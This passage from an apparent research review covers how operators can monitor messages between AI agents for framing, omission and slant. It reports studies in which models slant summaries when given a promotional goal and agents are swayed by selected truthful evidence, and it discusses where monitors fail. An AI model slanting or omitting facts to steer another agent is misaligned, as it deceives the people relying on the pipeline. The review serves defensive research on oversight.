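A phrase like "we agents" is enough to answer the first question, but the third and fourth often require a reader to infer who the outsiders are or what the writer thinks agents deserve. Disagreement on any of the four questions can change the combined label. A monitor that defined slant as "favours the deal, plays down a risk and discourages further checks" would have the same weakness, and would do better to report each of the three judgements separately.

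Qwen flagged 50 of the 97 posts as strong claims. Claude confirmed only 19 of those and found no strong claims in the other 47. This doesn't establish that Qwen flagged too many posts, because no person coded them and Claude may have been too strict. The sample is also too small to show that Qwen missed nothing. If 6% of all unflagged posts contained a strong claim, a sample of 47 would still contain none about one time in twenty. Since Qwen flagged only 5.7% of posts overall, it could have missed about as many strong claims as it flagged.

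The kappas also depend on the sample. Cha and Kim chose half of it from posts that Qwen had flagged, because a random sample of 100 would have contained only about six flagged posts. The claims came from very few accounts, and the top two produced 44% of them, so agreement partly measures how two models read those two accounts.

### When people disagree about the right answer

The scores for people matter because a detector's score only measures how well it matches somebody's labels. In *Can RAG-Based QA Stay Neutral?*, Lai, Zou and colleagues (2026) tested slant created by selecting facts that may all be true, which is the kind closest to the supplier message. They took left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning articles about the same event and extracted the facts relevant to a question. Five people then looked at 594 facts that only one side had reported and judged whether including each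 one could sway a reader.

The panel's annotators agreed only moderately with each other, scoring 0.46 on a variant of kappa. The automatic detector, which combined Google's Gemma 3 27B with a small classifier for loaded wording, matched the panel's overall verdicts with a kappa of 0.45. This was higher than the kappa of about 0.35 between a typical annotator and the rest of the panel.

The prompt asked Gemma to estimate what share of five annotators would call a fact biased, and included ten examples with real vote shares. The detector flagged a fact when its estimate reached 30%, so it could flag facts that most of the panel would have accepted. It is good at predicting whether people will call a fact biased, but it can't determine whether they are right. Lai and colleagues also treat the panel's labels as a reference signal, not as uncontested truth.

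An earlier step in the same study, judging whether another article reported the same fact, was much easier. People agreed with each other 83.5% of the time (kappa 0.67), and the model agreed with the human consensus 83.7% of the time. People can largely make this judgment from the two texts alone, while whether an omission would mislead a reader depends on what that reader already knows and cares about.

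A detector can score well even when people disagree about the labels. In *Threat Amplified, Blame Restrained* (2026), a study of news headlines about measles in Bangladesh, two coders had a kappa of only 0.48 on the stance of 153 items, yet a language model scored 0.89 against the final labels. A third analyst had settled the coders' 67 disagreements by applying the codebook's rules consistently. The model was also following written rules, so it had a good chance of reaching the same answers. Its score shows that it could apply the codebook, not that two readers would agree on a headline's stance, and the coders' kappa suggests that they often wouldn't. Even by the codebook's standard, the model missed about 17% of the blame.

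For their news tracker, Wang and colleagues had people review GPT-4o's labels instead of labelling the articles independently, because reasonable people often disagree about an article's lean and tone. This is a sensible way to catch obvious errors. But reviewers may accept a plausible label that they would never have chosen, so approval rates can be reassuringly high and can't be compared with kappas between independent coders.

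People disagree even about whether single words are biased. In *Visual Indicators to Increase the Detection of Linguistic Media Bias* (2026), three researchers with experience in the field marked biased words in short statements. Their agreement was 0.47 on Krippendorff's alpha, though the two most experienced reached 0.61. Of the 216 words that at least two of them marked, 97 were not marked by the third. If three experts read the slanted supplier message, one of them might well leave "some service interruptions" unmarked.

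The most useful benchmark for a detector is therefore a second person with the same instructions. By that standard, Claude's detection of mpox frames looks better than its raw scores suggest, but GPT-5.2's detection of temporal framing does not. GPT-5.2's precision and recall imply a kappa of about 0.35, whereas the annotators reached an alpha of 0.61 in English and 0.72 in German. The two measures differ slightly, so the comparison is rough, but the model clearly fell short of a trained person.

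Daffara and colleagues found that GPT-4o was less accurate on the frames that the original American annotators had disagreed about, even though they hadn't trained GPT-4o on those annotators' labels. They attribute both problems to poorly defined frames. If they are right, an operator could improve a monitor by first having two people code the same fifty messages and then rewriting the definition of any category on which the two disagree.

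### Detecting a frame and detecting influence

These scores measure how well a detector reproduces labels, not whether the text changed anyone's mind. Cha and Kim's study includes a small test of whether a labeled frame affects how much other accounts respond. Posts about events such as court rulings and security breaches drew 27% to 60% more comments than other posts, but making a strong claim about AI agents as a group had no visible additional effect. This is weak evidence about persuasion because comments measure attention.

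Messages can also influence readers without containing a frame that any of these detectors would find. The notes from overworked agents shifted their readers' political attitudes, though they rarely mentioned politics. In the shopping experiment, the order in which a request mentioned two preferences largely determined which product the agent bought. Most of the label sets in this section have no category for order, and a human coder would have had little reason to flag the request in either order.

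Human coders and AI recipients are different kinds of reader, which is a deeper problem than detector accuracy. Communication researchers build their theories about people and validate their categories with people. An AI purchasing agent may ignore a phrase that human experts consider loaded and react strongly to a sequence of facts they consider neutral. A detector that agreed perfectly with those experts (a kappa of 1) would still flag the phrase and miss the sequence of facts.

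## Does it help to compare a message with the evidence its sender had?

Comparing a message with the evidence its sender had helps, because a monitor can then see what the sender left out or made vaguer. But automated checks still miss most omissions, and nobody appears to have tested whether the most detailed measures of slant can flag individual messages. The comparison also can't catch a sender that read only one side, because it checks the message only against what the sender read.

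### What isn't in the message

An omission leaves nothing in the text to inspect. The slanted supplier message would read the same if every reference customer had stayed. A reader who sees "some service interruptions" can at least ask how many there were, but nothing in the message indicates that any customers left.

Researchers who study news have the same difficulty. They can collect every story a newsroom ran, but Scientific American's *Going beyond Fair and Balanced* explains that finding out what journalists chose to ignore is much harder, a problem known as the "unobserved population". The political scientist Tim Groeling avoided this problem by studying presidential approval polls, which television networks can run or withhold.

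Human Kinetics' *Gatekeeping information in sports media* describes a 1950 study in which David Manning White persuaded a newspaper editor, nicknamed "Mr. Gates", to note for a week why he rejected each story. The editor rejected 90% of the stories the news services sent. He considered some propaganda or trivial, and rejected others because he had already picked something similar.

An agent's reading is easier to record. The agent opens a file or a web page by calling a tool, and the program that runs the agent can save whatever the tool returns. If the operator keeps these logs, a monitor can look up everything the analyst read, including what it didn't pass on.

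### Scoring the supplier message

Giannouris and colleagues offer the most detailed way to compare a message with its sender's evidence. Their 160 scenarios cover eight fields, including finance, healthcare and law, and each contains three favourable and three adverse facts. A model receives the same six facts, in the same shuffled order, under two sets of instructions. The neutral instructions ask for a short summary to help someone decide. The other set gives the model a role, such as enrolment specialist for a health plan, and a goal, such as increasing enrolment, but never asks it to mislead anyone.

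Another model, Qwen3-8B, then matches sentences to the facts they express. Five measures use these matches to compare the promotional summary with the neutral one. The two supplier messages can serve as these summaries.

Selection compares the shares of favourable and adverse facts that a message includes:

selection = (favourable facts included / 3) − (adverse facts included / 3)

The neutral supplier message includes all the facts and scores 0. The slanted one includes all three favourable facts but only two of the adverse ones, so it scores 0.33.

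Emphasis compares how much text each side gets, in tokens. If a sentence expresses several facts, they share its tokens equally.

emphasis = (favourable tokens − adverse tokens) / (favourable tokens + adverse tokens)

If we count words instead of tokens, the neutral message has 20 favourable words and 20 adverse ones, so it scores 0. The slanted message has 20 favourable words and 12 adverse ones, so it scores (20 − 12)/32, or 0.25. A longer sales pitch with 45 favourable tokens out of 60 would score 0.5.

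The ordering measure pairs each favourable fact with each adverse fact, using only facts that appear in both messages. A pair scores 1 if the favourable fact comes first, 0 if it comes second, and 0.5 if both first appear in the same sentence.

ordering = average over shared pairs of (score in slanted message − score in neutral message)

The supplier messages share three favourable and two adverse facts, which makes six pairs of one favourable and one adverse fact. The favourable fact comes first in all six pairs in the slanted message and in three in the neutral message, so the result is 3/6, or 0.5. The departed customers don't affect this measure because only one message mentions them.

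Specificity loss is the share of the evidence's numbers that a message drops:

specificity loss = 1 − (numbers kept / numbers in the evidence)

The slanted message includes the 12%, 5 days and 2 years but omits the 3 outages, 36 months and 25%, so it scores 0.5.

Framing, in this narrower sense, measures the wording of the facts that a message does include. Qwen3-8B gives a fact 1 if the wording favours the goal more than a plain statement would, −1 if it favours the goal less, and 0 otherwise. The score is the average:

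framing = sum of wording scores / number of facts scored

A fact that appears in two sentences counts twice. The slanted message softens two of its five facts, the outages and the lock-in, and scores 0.4.

The table sets these figures beside the average shifts for three of the 12 model configurations in the study.

| Measure | Supplier example | GPT-5.4 | DeepSeek v4, reasoning | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
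| Selection | 0.33 | 0.000 | 0.002 | 0.031 |
| Emphasis | 0.25 | 0.015 | 0.068 | 0.146 |
| Ordering | 0.50 | 0.061 | 0.171 | 0.085 |
| Specificity loss | 0.50 | 0.008 | 0.026 | 0.027 |
| Framing | 0.40 | 0.196 | 0.305 | 0.234 |

The supplier example is exaggerated. Its five scores average about 0.40, while the most distorted configuration, DeepSeek v4 with reasoning, averaged 0.114.

The models omitted only slightly more adverse facts when they had something to promote. Neutral summaries kept 99.6% of these facts, about one percentage point more than promotional ones. However, the framing score rose significantly for all 12 configurations and the ordering score for 11. GPT-5.4's framing score of 0.196 roughly means that the wording of one fact in five moved a step towards the goal.

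The study's compostable packaging scenario shows how a summary can keep every adverse fact and still be slanted. The packaging costs 12% more per unit. In its neutral summary, Qwen3 32B wrote that this might affect profit margins. In its promotional summary, the model put the same 12% under the heading "Challenges & Mitigation", followed it with three ways to offset the cost, and then recommended a pilot rollout.

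Reasoning didn't reliably reduce distortion. It raised DeepSeek v4's average from 0.064 to 0.114, but lowered Qwen3 32B's from 0.078 to 0.067. Most models hardly distorted legal scenarios, and distorted those about media, workplaces and finance the most.

### Averages and single messages

JANUS compares averages over many scenarios and hasn't been tested as a way to flag individual messages. Giannouris and colleagues give no threshold for flagging a message and no false-positive rate. A real average shift can be a poor guide to any one message. For GPT-5.4's ordering score, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.021 to 0.101 over 160 scenarios. This implies that the shift had a standard deviation of about 0.26 across scenarios, more than four times its average size. Many of the promotional summaries probably ordered the facts no more favourably than the neutral ones did.

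Another weakness of the framing score is that it depends on a model's judgement. When Giannouris and colleagues labelled 100 of Qwen3-8B's framing judgements by hand, they agreed with 79 of them, a kappa of 0.685. Of the 33 facts Qwen had marked as favouring the goal, they agreed on 25. They therefore treat the scores of individual examples as open to interpretation. With Llama 3.1 70B as the judge, the average framing shift in the same Qwen3-8B summaries rose from 0.185 to 0.294, so an operator who changed judges would have to reset any threshold.

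Using the method in a pipeline would also require a neutral message to compare with. The operator could rerun the analyst on the same file with neutral instructions. But if the analyst favours signing contracts even under neutral instructions, both messages will lean that way and the difference between them will be close to zero.

Someone would also have to mark each fact in the file as favourable or adverse. A model could probably do this when the facts are clear. In the study, Llama 3.1 70B recovered the intended label for 95% of the facts, which the researchers had chosen because they plainly counted for or against.

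An operator who controls the sender's instructions has a simpler option, which is to ask the sender not to soften, amplify or leave out any fact. When Giannouris and colleagues added this request, the framing shift fell from 0.185 to 0.065 for Qwen3-8B and from 0.234 to 0.087 for Llama 3.1 8B.

### Summaries of long documents

The low rate of omission in this test may not apply to ordinary pipelines. Six short facts are easy to repeat in full, but an analyst that condenses a fifty-page file has to leave most of it out.

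*When Summaries Distort Decisions* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested much heavier compression. Models cut 300 management discussions from quarterly filings and 297 earnings-call transcripts, all from large American companies, to about 4% or 5% of their length. Two other models then read either the original or the summary and made a bullish, neutral or bearish judgment about the company.

With summaries by GPT-5.4 mini, the decision changed for 31.5% of the filings and 24.9% of the transcripts, compared with 7.0% and 5.7% when the same two models reread the originals. This is some of the clearest evidence that one model's summary can change another model's decision without any instruction to slant the summary or any persuasive goal.

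Much of the problem, though not all of it, was missing context. Caveats, comparisons and offsetting facts made up 25% of the facts in the filings but only 9% of those in the summaries. Lee and colleagues added the dropped context back to the summaries of filings whose call had changed. This restored the original call in 37% of cases, compared with 16% to 19% when they added the same number of random or boilerplate facts. The gap was narrower for transcripts, at 33% compared with 19% to 27%.

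Some models' summaries made the calls more bullish and others' made them more bearish, and any two models' summaries led to different calls on about a quarter of the documents. Lee and colleagues had an agent compare summaries by two models, search the original wherever they differed, and keep the one with better support. The call then changed for 19.5% of filings and 19.9% of transcripts. Asking a single model to keep the caveats did nearly as well, at 21.2% and 22.1%, and the difference wasn't statistically significant.

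A summary can change a reader's decision without making it worse. In a commercial system that forecasts share returns, the checked summaries led to better forecasts than the full documents did. Comparing a summary with the full documents helps show what it left out, but some omissions can help the reader.

A much simpler check compares the tone of a summary with the tone of its source. *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues, 2025) did this for product reviews and news interviews, using four models that are now old and mostly small. The tone category (positive, neutral or negative) changed in about 22% of summaries. Most of these changes were into or out of neutral, and no model reversed the tone in more than 4% of its summaries. A monitor that flagged every change of tone would therefore flag about one in five ordinary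 summaries, often only because the summary was more neutral than its source. The paper also found that about 6% of summaries were noticeably closer to the first third of the text than to the middle.

People frame their summaries too. In *Frame In, Frame Out* (2025), Pastorino and Moosavi compared one-sentence summaries of BBC articles by 27 systems with human-written ones. A jury of three models labelled a summary as framed if it steered the reader towards an interpretation, and these labels matched those of experts fairly well (a kappa of about 0.61). After correcting for the jury's errors, Pastorino and Moosavi estimate that people framed about 53% of political summaries and 31% of those on health and science. Larger models, such as GPT-4 and Claude, often had higher rates. If people frame summaries this often, a frame alone is poor evidence that a sender is trying to steer anyone.

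### Finding the missing fact

A monitor that has the evidence still has to notice what is missing from the message, and language models have been bad at this. In *AbsenceBench*, Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) gave models a document and a copy with about a tenth of its lines removed, then asked for the missing lines. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning, reached an average F1 of 0.71. No model exceeded 0.40 on changes to computer code. When the researchers inserted lines instead of removing them, the three models they tested this way scored at least 0.86. The models also did worse when fewer lines were missing, so a single dropped fact may be especially hard for a monitor to notice.

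Fu and colleagues suggest that these models miss omissions because their attention mechanism works by linking to pieces of text, and a gap contains no text to link to. Marking each gap with a placeholder improved scores considerably, but a monitor would have to find the omission before it could add the placeholder.

These models date from 2025 or earlier, and an ordinary file-comparison program could do this task perfectly, but it would not help when the message is a rewritten summary. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) studied this harder case in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, using notes that AI systems write from medical consultations. They built complete notes, then made flawed copies by removing, adding or altering one fact. A model judged the notes with access to the consultation's transcript. The researchers tried eight designs, which varied what the judge checked, whether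 it gave a verdict or a score, and whether they asked it once or eight times.

When the flaw was content that had been added or altered, the judge scored the flawed note lower than its complete counterpart in 79% to 94% of cases, counting ties as half. For omissions, it did so in 50% to 63% of cases, where guessing would give 50%. When there was only one note to read, as in real use, the best score-based design flagged 8.3% of notes with an omission and 6.5% of complete notes.

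Fox and colleagues found that it helped to have a model list the important facts in the transcript without seeing the note, then check whether the note contained each one, rather than ask it whether anything was missing. This flagged 24.6% of the notes with omissions and 2.7% of the complete notes, and each flag named the missing fact. A single prompt that told the model to do the same thing, with plenty of room to reason, flagged 36.9% of the notes with omissions and 6.2% of the complete notes, at about a tenth of the cost per note.

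For the supplier message, such a monitor would list the facts in the file, such as the outages, the lock-in and the departed customers, then look for each in the message. It would have a good chance of noticing that the departed customers were missing. But even the better method missed nearly two-thirds of the omissions. Both methods also failed when the researchers had deleted the main statement of a fact but left a second mention elsewhere in the note. A sender that moved the outages from the first line to a passing remark would be making a similar change.

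Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026), in *COVERAGE-TRACE*, avoid asking a model for its opinion. They change one fact in the source and measure how much less likely the summary becomes:

change = L(summary, given the original source) − L(summary, given the altered source)

L is the average log-probability that a model assigns to each token of the summary. Suppose the monitor changes "25% of reference customers have left" to "40%" in the analyst's file. If the summary reports 25%, it now fits the file less well, so L should fall. If the summary never mentions the customers, L should change little, which suggests that the analyst left them out.

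Averaging over several such alterations gave an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83, depending on the model, on 80 pairs of meeting summaries, one with a given fact and one without it. The best method that only compared the summary with the fact scored 0.64. But rewording the fact without changing its meaning also affected the probabilities. When Karkehabadi and colleagues used a single alteration and subtracted the effect of rewording, the AUROC was only 0.59 to 0.62. The method also works on only one fact at a time, which someone has to choose.

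### Which facts matter?

Every method in the last few paragraphs needs a list of facts that the message should contain, and people and models disagree about what belongs on it. When Fox and colleagues had two models grade the importance of the same medical details without guidance, their agreement was low, with a kappa of only 0.18. With a written rubric, two graders reached 0.66. The second test used different models and more items, so the rubric may not explain all of the improvement. Still, the results suggest that an operator should write down what matters in a supplier report before using a monitor to look for omissions.

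A longer list of facts isn't always better. One simple version of the fact-by-fact check in the same study listed about 62 facts per consultation and flagged any note that omitted one or more of them. It flagged 98.7% of the complete notes, because no sensible note contains all 62. A good summary leaves out details the reader is better off without, such as the supplier's office address and logo colour when an analyst writes to a purchasing agent.

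Another approach is to use earlier summaries to learn which information matters. *OmitEHR* (Lin, 2026) describes a model trained to predict which sentences in hospital records clinicians include when they summarise a patient's stay. The system then lists any important sentence that an AI summary doesn't cover. In a review of 25 hospital stays, the system found an average of 5.6 omissions per summary that at least one of two clinicians confirmed as meaningful, compared with 3.3 for a system that used a language model throughout. Checking a summary took under 20 seconds and cost between 3 and 13 cents.

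This would suit a company with a large archive of good supplier reports. But a monitor trained on the archive would also reproduce its omissions. If earlier analysts rarely mentioned departed customers, the monitor would treat that information as unimportant.

A fact's importance also depends on the reader. A 36-month lock-in is a drawback for a company that may change suppliers next year, but it could be an advantage for one that wants a fixed price. A monitor would therefore need the purchasing agent's task as well as the analyst's file.

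### When the evidence is one-sided or missing

A message can match its evidence and still be slanted, because the evidence itself may be slanted. Lai and colleagues show how slant gets from news sources into a summary. Each model answered a question after reading left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning articles on an event. They measured how many of the articles' unbiased facts each answer covered, and what share of the answer consisted of facts their detector labelled as slanted.

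GPT-4o mini covered the largest share of the unbiased facts, 58.7%, but also had the highest share of slanted facts. Llama 2 7B had the lowest share of slanted facts, 7.6%, but its coverage of the unbiased facts was 11 percentage points lower. In a test of eight models on 500 questions, the answers repeated roughly 40% to 65% of the slanted facts from each side. In the main experiment, models repeated right-leaning facts slightly more often than centrist ones, but the difference could be due to chance for every model. Newer and larger models were no better overall.

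Attempts to reduce the slant mostly reduced how much the answers covered. Further training cut Llama 2's share of slanted facts from 7.9% to 2.6%, but it also cut the coverage of unbiased facts from 44.7% to 22.8%. A monitor should therefore measure coverage as well as slant, because otherwise a sender could improve its score by leaving more out.

Lai and colleagues could trace each fact to a side because they had chosen the three articles themselves. An analyst agent usually chooses its own sources. If it reads the supplier's website but never opens the customer reviews, its message can reflect everything in the log and still favour the supplier. This choice can matter a lot, since in the experiment with arguments from Britannica, a single dissenting argument sometimes reversed a model's answer.

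The operator can reduce this problem by logging the analyst's searches as well as the pages it opened. The search results partly show what the analyst passed over, though a title may reveal little about a page's content. The monitor could also run its own search, though this would repeat some of the analyst's work.

Without a log, the monitor may still be able to compare several reports on the same subject. Lei and Huang (2025), in *Multi-document Summarization through Multi-document Event Relation Graph Reasoning in LLMs*, link mentions of the same event across news articles, which shows which events only one outlet reported. They use this to write more neutral summaries, and haven't tested it as a detector of framing. An operator could ask three analysts for separate reports on the suppliers and look for facts that only one includes. This wouldn't reveal a fact that all three left out,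 which might well happen if the analysts are copies of the same model.

Even a complete log of what the sender read may not include the original evidence. Suppose another agent summarizes the analyst's slanted supplier message before it reaches the purchasing agent. The summarizing agent's log contains the analyst's message but not the original file, so the summary could match the log and still omit the departed customers. To catch the omission, the monitor would have to trace the information back to the file the analyst read.

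## Can a monitor detect influence by watching the recipient?

A monitor that watches the recipient can detect that a message influenced it, even if nothing in the text looks slanted. But confirming the effect of one message may take hundreds of runs, and the effect alone doesn't show whether framing or good evidence caused it. Nobody appears to have tested this approach for detecting framing.

### Asking the agent where it stands

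A stance probe is the most direct way to watch a recipient. The monitor copies everything the agent has read so far, asks the copy a fixed question, and then discards the copy so that the question can't affect the agent's work.

*Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* used stance probes in 4,400 simulated discussions. The simulations covered four models (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and two versions of Gemini 2.5), five networks of 18 to 42 agents, and 55 policy statements. Each discussion had either one persuader or two opposing ones, and the agents posted, commented and reposted for ten rounds. After each round, the experimenters probed every recipient's stance and scored it from 0 (against) to 1 (for). They also logged who wrote each post, who saw it and how it reached them.

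With one persuader arguing for the statement, 53.4% of the GPT-4o recipients moved at least 0.10 towards it and ended in favour. With two opposing persuaders, the most common pattern was to start near neutral and swing back and forth, as 57.8% of the GPT-4o recipients did. Average final stances were then close to the one the model took when it had read nothing. A monitor that probed agents only at the start and the end could easily miss these swings.

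The log helps link shifts to particular senders. When there were two persuaders, each additional post a GPT-4o recipient saw from the supporter was associated with a rise of 0.0055 in its next score, and each one from the opponent with a fall of 0.0069. Recipients saw about 50 posts from each side, so the experimenters estimated a total effect of 0.16 to 0.32, depending on the model and the side. Posts that other recipients had passed on had a smaller but still measurable effect.

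With one persuader, most agents moved towards the persuader, but the number of posts an agent saw barely predicted its next shift. Perhaps a few extra posts make little difference when the whole feed leans one way. A purchasing agent that hears from one analyst is in a similar position, so a monitor might not be able to explain the agent's shift from a log of what it read.

The shifts may also be larger than in an ordinary pipeline. Each recipient's prompt described its current stance, based on the probe, so a shift in one round could reinforce itself in the next.

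### Movement that the text doesn't show

Recipients announced a reversal in only 0.18% of their messages and a firmer view in 0.11%, while they softened an earlier position in 12.4%. The plans that persuaders wrote before posting were also an imperfect guide, because only 72.7% of the persuasion techniques in them, such as appeals to what others think, appeared in the posts.

The text may still have been useful, because an agent can express a new opinion without announcing that it is new. A monitor that estimated the stance of every post and compared early posts with late ones might have detected much of the change in opinion, but the experimenters didn't test one.

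Hsu and colleagues provide stronger evidence that text alone can mislead, because they compared each run with one on the same case without the public comments. Even when the first agent's written reason restated none of the comments' claims, its stance shifted by 0.147, nearly as much as the overall average of 0.171.

The average shift shrank along the chain, to 0.105 at the second agent and 0.078 at the third. These agents had the official evidence but not the comments, and they tended to move back towards their own reading of that evidence. A monitor would therefore do best to probe the first recipient.

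When agents passed on only their verdict and confidence, without the written reason, most of the later shift disappeared. The written reasons evidently carried most of the influence, but not as claims that a reader could trace to the comments.

A monitor could also look inside the model. *How Do LLMs Persuade?* (2025) trains simple classifiers, also called probes, on a model's internal activations to find the point in a conversation where persuasion succeeds. This requires access to the model's internals, which companies that sell the use of their models usually don't provide.

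### Changes that nobody caused

Agents also change their answers when nobody has tried to influence them. Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, had five copies of GPT-4o answer multiple-choice questions and kept 1,040 questions on which the copies disagreed. They then asked each copy the same questions again in separate trials. In one trial the copy reconsidered its answer on its own, in another it saw the other copies' answers, and in a third it also saw their reasoning.

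When the copies reconsidered without seeing each other's choices, 37.0% of answers changed. Of the answers that had not changed, 29.3% switched to another copy's answer once the copy could see the others' choices. A monitor that only compared answers before and after the copies saw those choices would have greatly overestimated the others' influence, because 55.1% of the answers that changed had also changed in the trial where the copies couldn't see them.

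The rates are high partly because GPT-4o was unsure about these questions. They also vary between models, from 11.9% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash to 74.1% for Qwen3-Plus, and with the wording of the follow-up. On another set of questions, GPT-4o changed 8.8% of its answers after a neutral request to answer again and 16.7% after a request to reconsider. An operator would need to measure this background rate for each model and each probe before treating any shift as a sign of influence.

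### The paired-reading test

A better control is a paired-reading test, in which some copies of the recipient read the original message and others read a neutral rewrite. The monitor then compares the two groups' choices. Because both versions contain the same facts, any difference must come from the presentation or from chance.

Suppose the purchasing agent signs the contract in 80% of runs after reading the analyst's message and in 55% after reading the rewrite. With 100 runs of each, the standard error of the difference, which is the typical size of chance variation, is

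√(0.80 × 0.20 / 100 + 0.55 × 0.45 / 100) = 0.064

The difference of 0.25 is about 3.9 standard errors, which chance would almost never produce. With 10 runs of each, the standard error is 0.20, so the same difference is only about 1.2 standard errors. Chance would produce a difference that large, in either direction, about one time in five.

A reliable check on this message therefore takes about 200 runs of a decision that the agent would otherwise make once. Smaller effects require many more runs. If the rates were 80% and 75%, the monitor would need about 2,100 runs of each version to reach 3.9 standard errors. The test makes sense for a large contract but not for every routine note.

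An operator can sometimes avoid sampling many runs by using the model's answer probabilities, as a stance probe does. If the agent answers directly, one run of each version gives the probability of signing. But most new agents reason before answering, and their choice depends on the reasoning they happen to write, so the monitor still has to sample many runs.

A rewrite based only on the slanted supplier message could change the order and replace promotional words, but it couldn't turn "multi-year" back into 36 months or mention the departed customers. Comparing it with the original would test the effect of order and wording, but not of omissions. A rewrite based on the analyst's file could restore the missing facts, but then the two versions would contain different information. The operator could run both comparisons to separate the effect of presentation from the effect of missing or vague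 facts.

Checking the rewrite also takes care. When Zhang and colleagues reworded their scenarios as conversational prompts, two of them reviewed every paraphrase to make sure the decision, constraints, numbers and relation between gains and losses had stayed the same. They also ran each wording three times to compare the differences between wordings with the differences between repeats. An automatic monitor would have to both check its rewrites and repeat its runs.

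### How close have experiments come?

Parts of the test already exist as defences against prompt injection. *AgentSentry* (2026) replays an agent's step with the original tool output and with a cleaned version, then compares the actions the agent proposes in each case, without carrying them out. In one defence in *INFUSE* (2026), a model rewrites incoming text as "neutral, factual information only". A monitor for framing could combine the two methods, though the rewriting model might introduce its own slant.

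In the closest experiment on framing, Margolin (2026, *A Push Down the Mountain*) put the small model Gemma 3 12B in charge of a simulated silver-trading desk. Another bank's trader asked it six times to help manipulate the price, in requests adapted from transcripts in a real court case. Margolin ran ten simulations with each wording. The table shows what each wording added to the first request, "Can you help me push silver down?", and how often the agent traded in the requested direction over all six requests.

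| Wording | Added to the first request, in brief | Went along |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Nothing | 5% |
| Gain | We both profit if the price drops | 10% |
| Credit | We both profit, and your weight makes it happen | 18% |
| Loss | We are both losing if the price stays up | 25% |
| Blame | We are both losing, and you must change that | 33% |

The increases for loss, blame and credit are statistically significant, but the increase for gain is not. A monitor that compared the neutral and blame versions would have detected a large effect on the agent's actions, not just on what it said.

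But this isn't a strict paired reading. The neutral version omits who profits or loses, so the added sentences change the information as well as the framing. Unlike the supplier message, every version also contains an open request to break the rules. Margolin's study is still in progress and covers few simulations.

Margolin reports that the framing worked mainly through the accumulated conversation, which would make paired reading harder. In these simulations, the other bank framed all 58 of its messages, so a monitor that replaced only the latest message with a neutral version would leave most of the framing in place.

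A cleaner test would be to give a purchasing agent the neutral and promotional summaries that Giannouris and colleagues collected, and see whether its choices differ.

### Influence measured in bits

Frey and Ethayarajh (2026), in *Mecha-nudges for Machines*, offer a common unit for comparing the influence of different texts. A "mecha-nudge" is a change in how choices are presented that systematically influences AI agents without making the choice materially harder for people. To measure a text's influence on a decision, Frey and Ethayarajh calculate how much the text helps a model predict that decision:

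information = log₂(probability of the decision, given the text) − log₂(probability without the text)

For example, suppose the purchasing agent signs, and a model gives signing a probability of 0.5 without the message and 0.8 with it. The message then scores log₂(0.8 / 0.5), or 0.68 bits. The maximum for an evenly balanced yes-or-no decision is 1 bit. The score is negative if the message made the actual decision look less likely.

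Frey and Ethayarajh applied this to the online marketplace Etsy, using over six million product listings. GPT-5-mini decided whether to select or pass over listings, and versions of Llama 3.1 8B learned to predict its decisions with and without the listing text. Text from before ChatGPT's release provided an average of 0.645 bits of information about those decisions. Later text provided 0.143 bits more, out of a possible 0.355. In a human study, the newer listings were no more informative about people's choices than the older ones.

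The data can't show that ChatGPT's release caused the rise, or that sellers were trying to influence AI agents. Frey and Ethayarajh tested whether AI rewriting could explain the rise by having GPT-5-mini reword the old listings without changing their facts. The average rose by only 0.019 bits. This test resembles a paired reading, and it suggests that ordinary rewording has little effect on how predictable an agent's decisions are. It is weaker evidence about slanted rewording, because they hadn't asked GPT-5-mini to favour a product.

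Bits also measure only how predictable a decision is, so a message that reliably leads an agent to sign can get the same score as one that reliably leads it to refuse. The method is better suited to auditing a sender's past output than to checking one new report, because an operator needs many messages and decisions to train the two predictors.

### Good evidence moves agents too

The main objection to watching the recipient is that agents should respond to good evidence. If a message correctly reports that a quarter of a supplier's reference customers have left, the purchasing agent should become less willing to sign. A monitor that flagged every large shift in the recipient's position would flag some of the most useful messages in the pipeline.

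Hu, He and colleagues (2026) tested this problem in *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*, using 223 feeds of truthful posts that together suggested a rumour without establishing it. For each post, they measured "belief pull", which is how much reading that post alone changed the log-odds that a model would call the rumour true. Removing the post with the strongest pull reversed the model's "true" verdict in 15.5% of feeds, compared with 4.8% for a random other post. So watching the recipient can identify which message matters.

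Measuring how strongly a message pulled on the recipient's beliefs didn't show whether that pull was justified. Hu and colleagues built artificial worlds in which they knew every fact, and measured how much this pull varied between the posts in a feed. They set a threshold that 10% of feeds of short, plain fragments would exceed, but between 81% and 100% of narratives whose evidence properly supported their conclusion exceeded it.

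Some of this failure came from the format, since full narratives differ from short fragments regardless of what they claim. But comparing misleading narratives with supported ones didn't help either. For one model, the supported narratives usually had higher scores, and for another, the two groups were nearly indistinguishable.

Hu and colleagues therefore built a monitor that looks for support for the claim instead of influence. It checks whether any single post would establish the claim if accurate, or whether the posts only make it plausible. It flagged 91% of the misleading feeds and 4% of ordinary feeds about the same events. This comparison overstates the monitor's performance, because the ordinary feeds weren't written to promote a claim. When Hu and colleagues composed feeds in the same promotional way for claims that weren't rumours, the monitor found direct support in only 39% of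 them.

This kind of check suits factual claims, such as how many hostages are in a building. It would be less useful for the supplier contract, because no single fact shows that signing is right.

In *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) propose putting a similar check inside the agents. The system would record each change of belief with its evidence, and limit changes that have weak evidence but strong signs of manipulation. They haven't tested it, and someone would still have to decide how much evidence is enough.

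Another possible standard is Bayes' rule, which determines how much new evidence should change a probability. *BASIL* (2025) uses it to judge whether a model has shifted too far towards a user's opinion. But the rule needs probabilities as inputs, and nobody knows exactly how likely three outages would be if the supplier were a good choice.

### Discernment or stubbornness?

An agent that never changes its mind is safe from framing but can't learn from a good report. Basta, Haghighi and colleagues (2026), in *Correction or Manipulation?*, separate an agent's ability to tell the difference from its general readiness to give way. They had simulated users challenge seven models' answers, both when the user was right and when the user was wrong. If H is the share of valid corrections an agent accepts and F is the share of wrong challenges it accepts, its sensitivity is

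d′ = z(H) − z(F)

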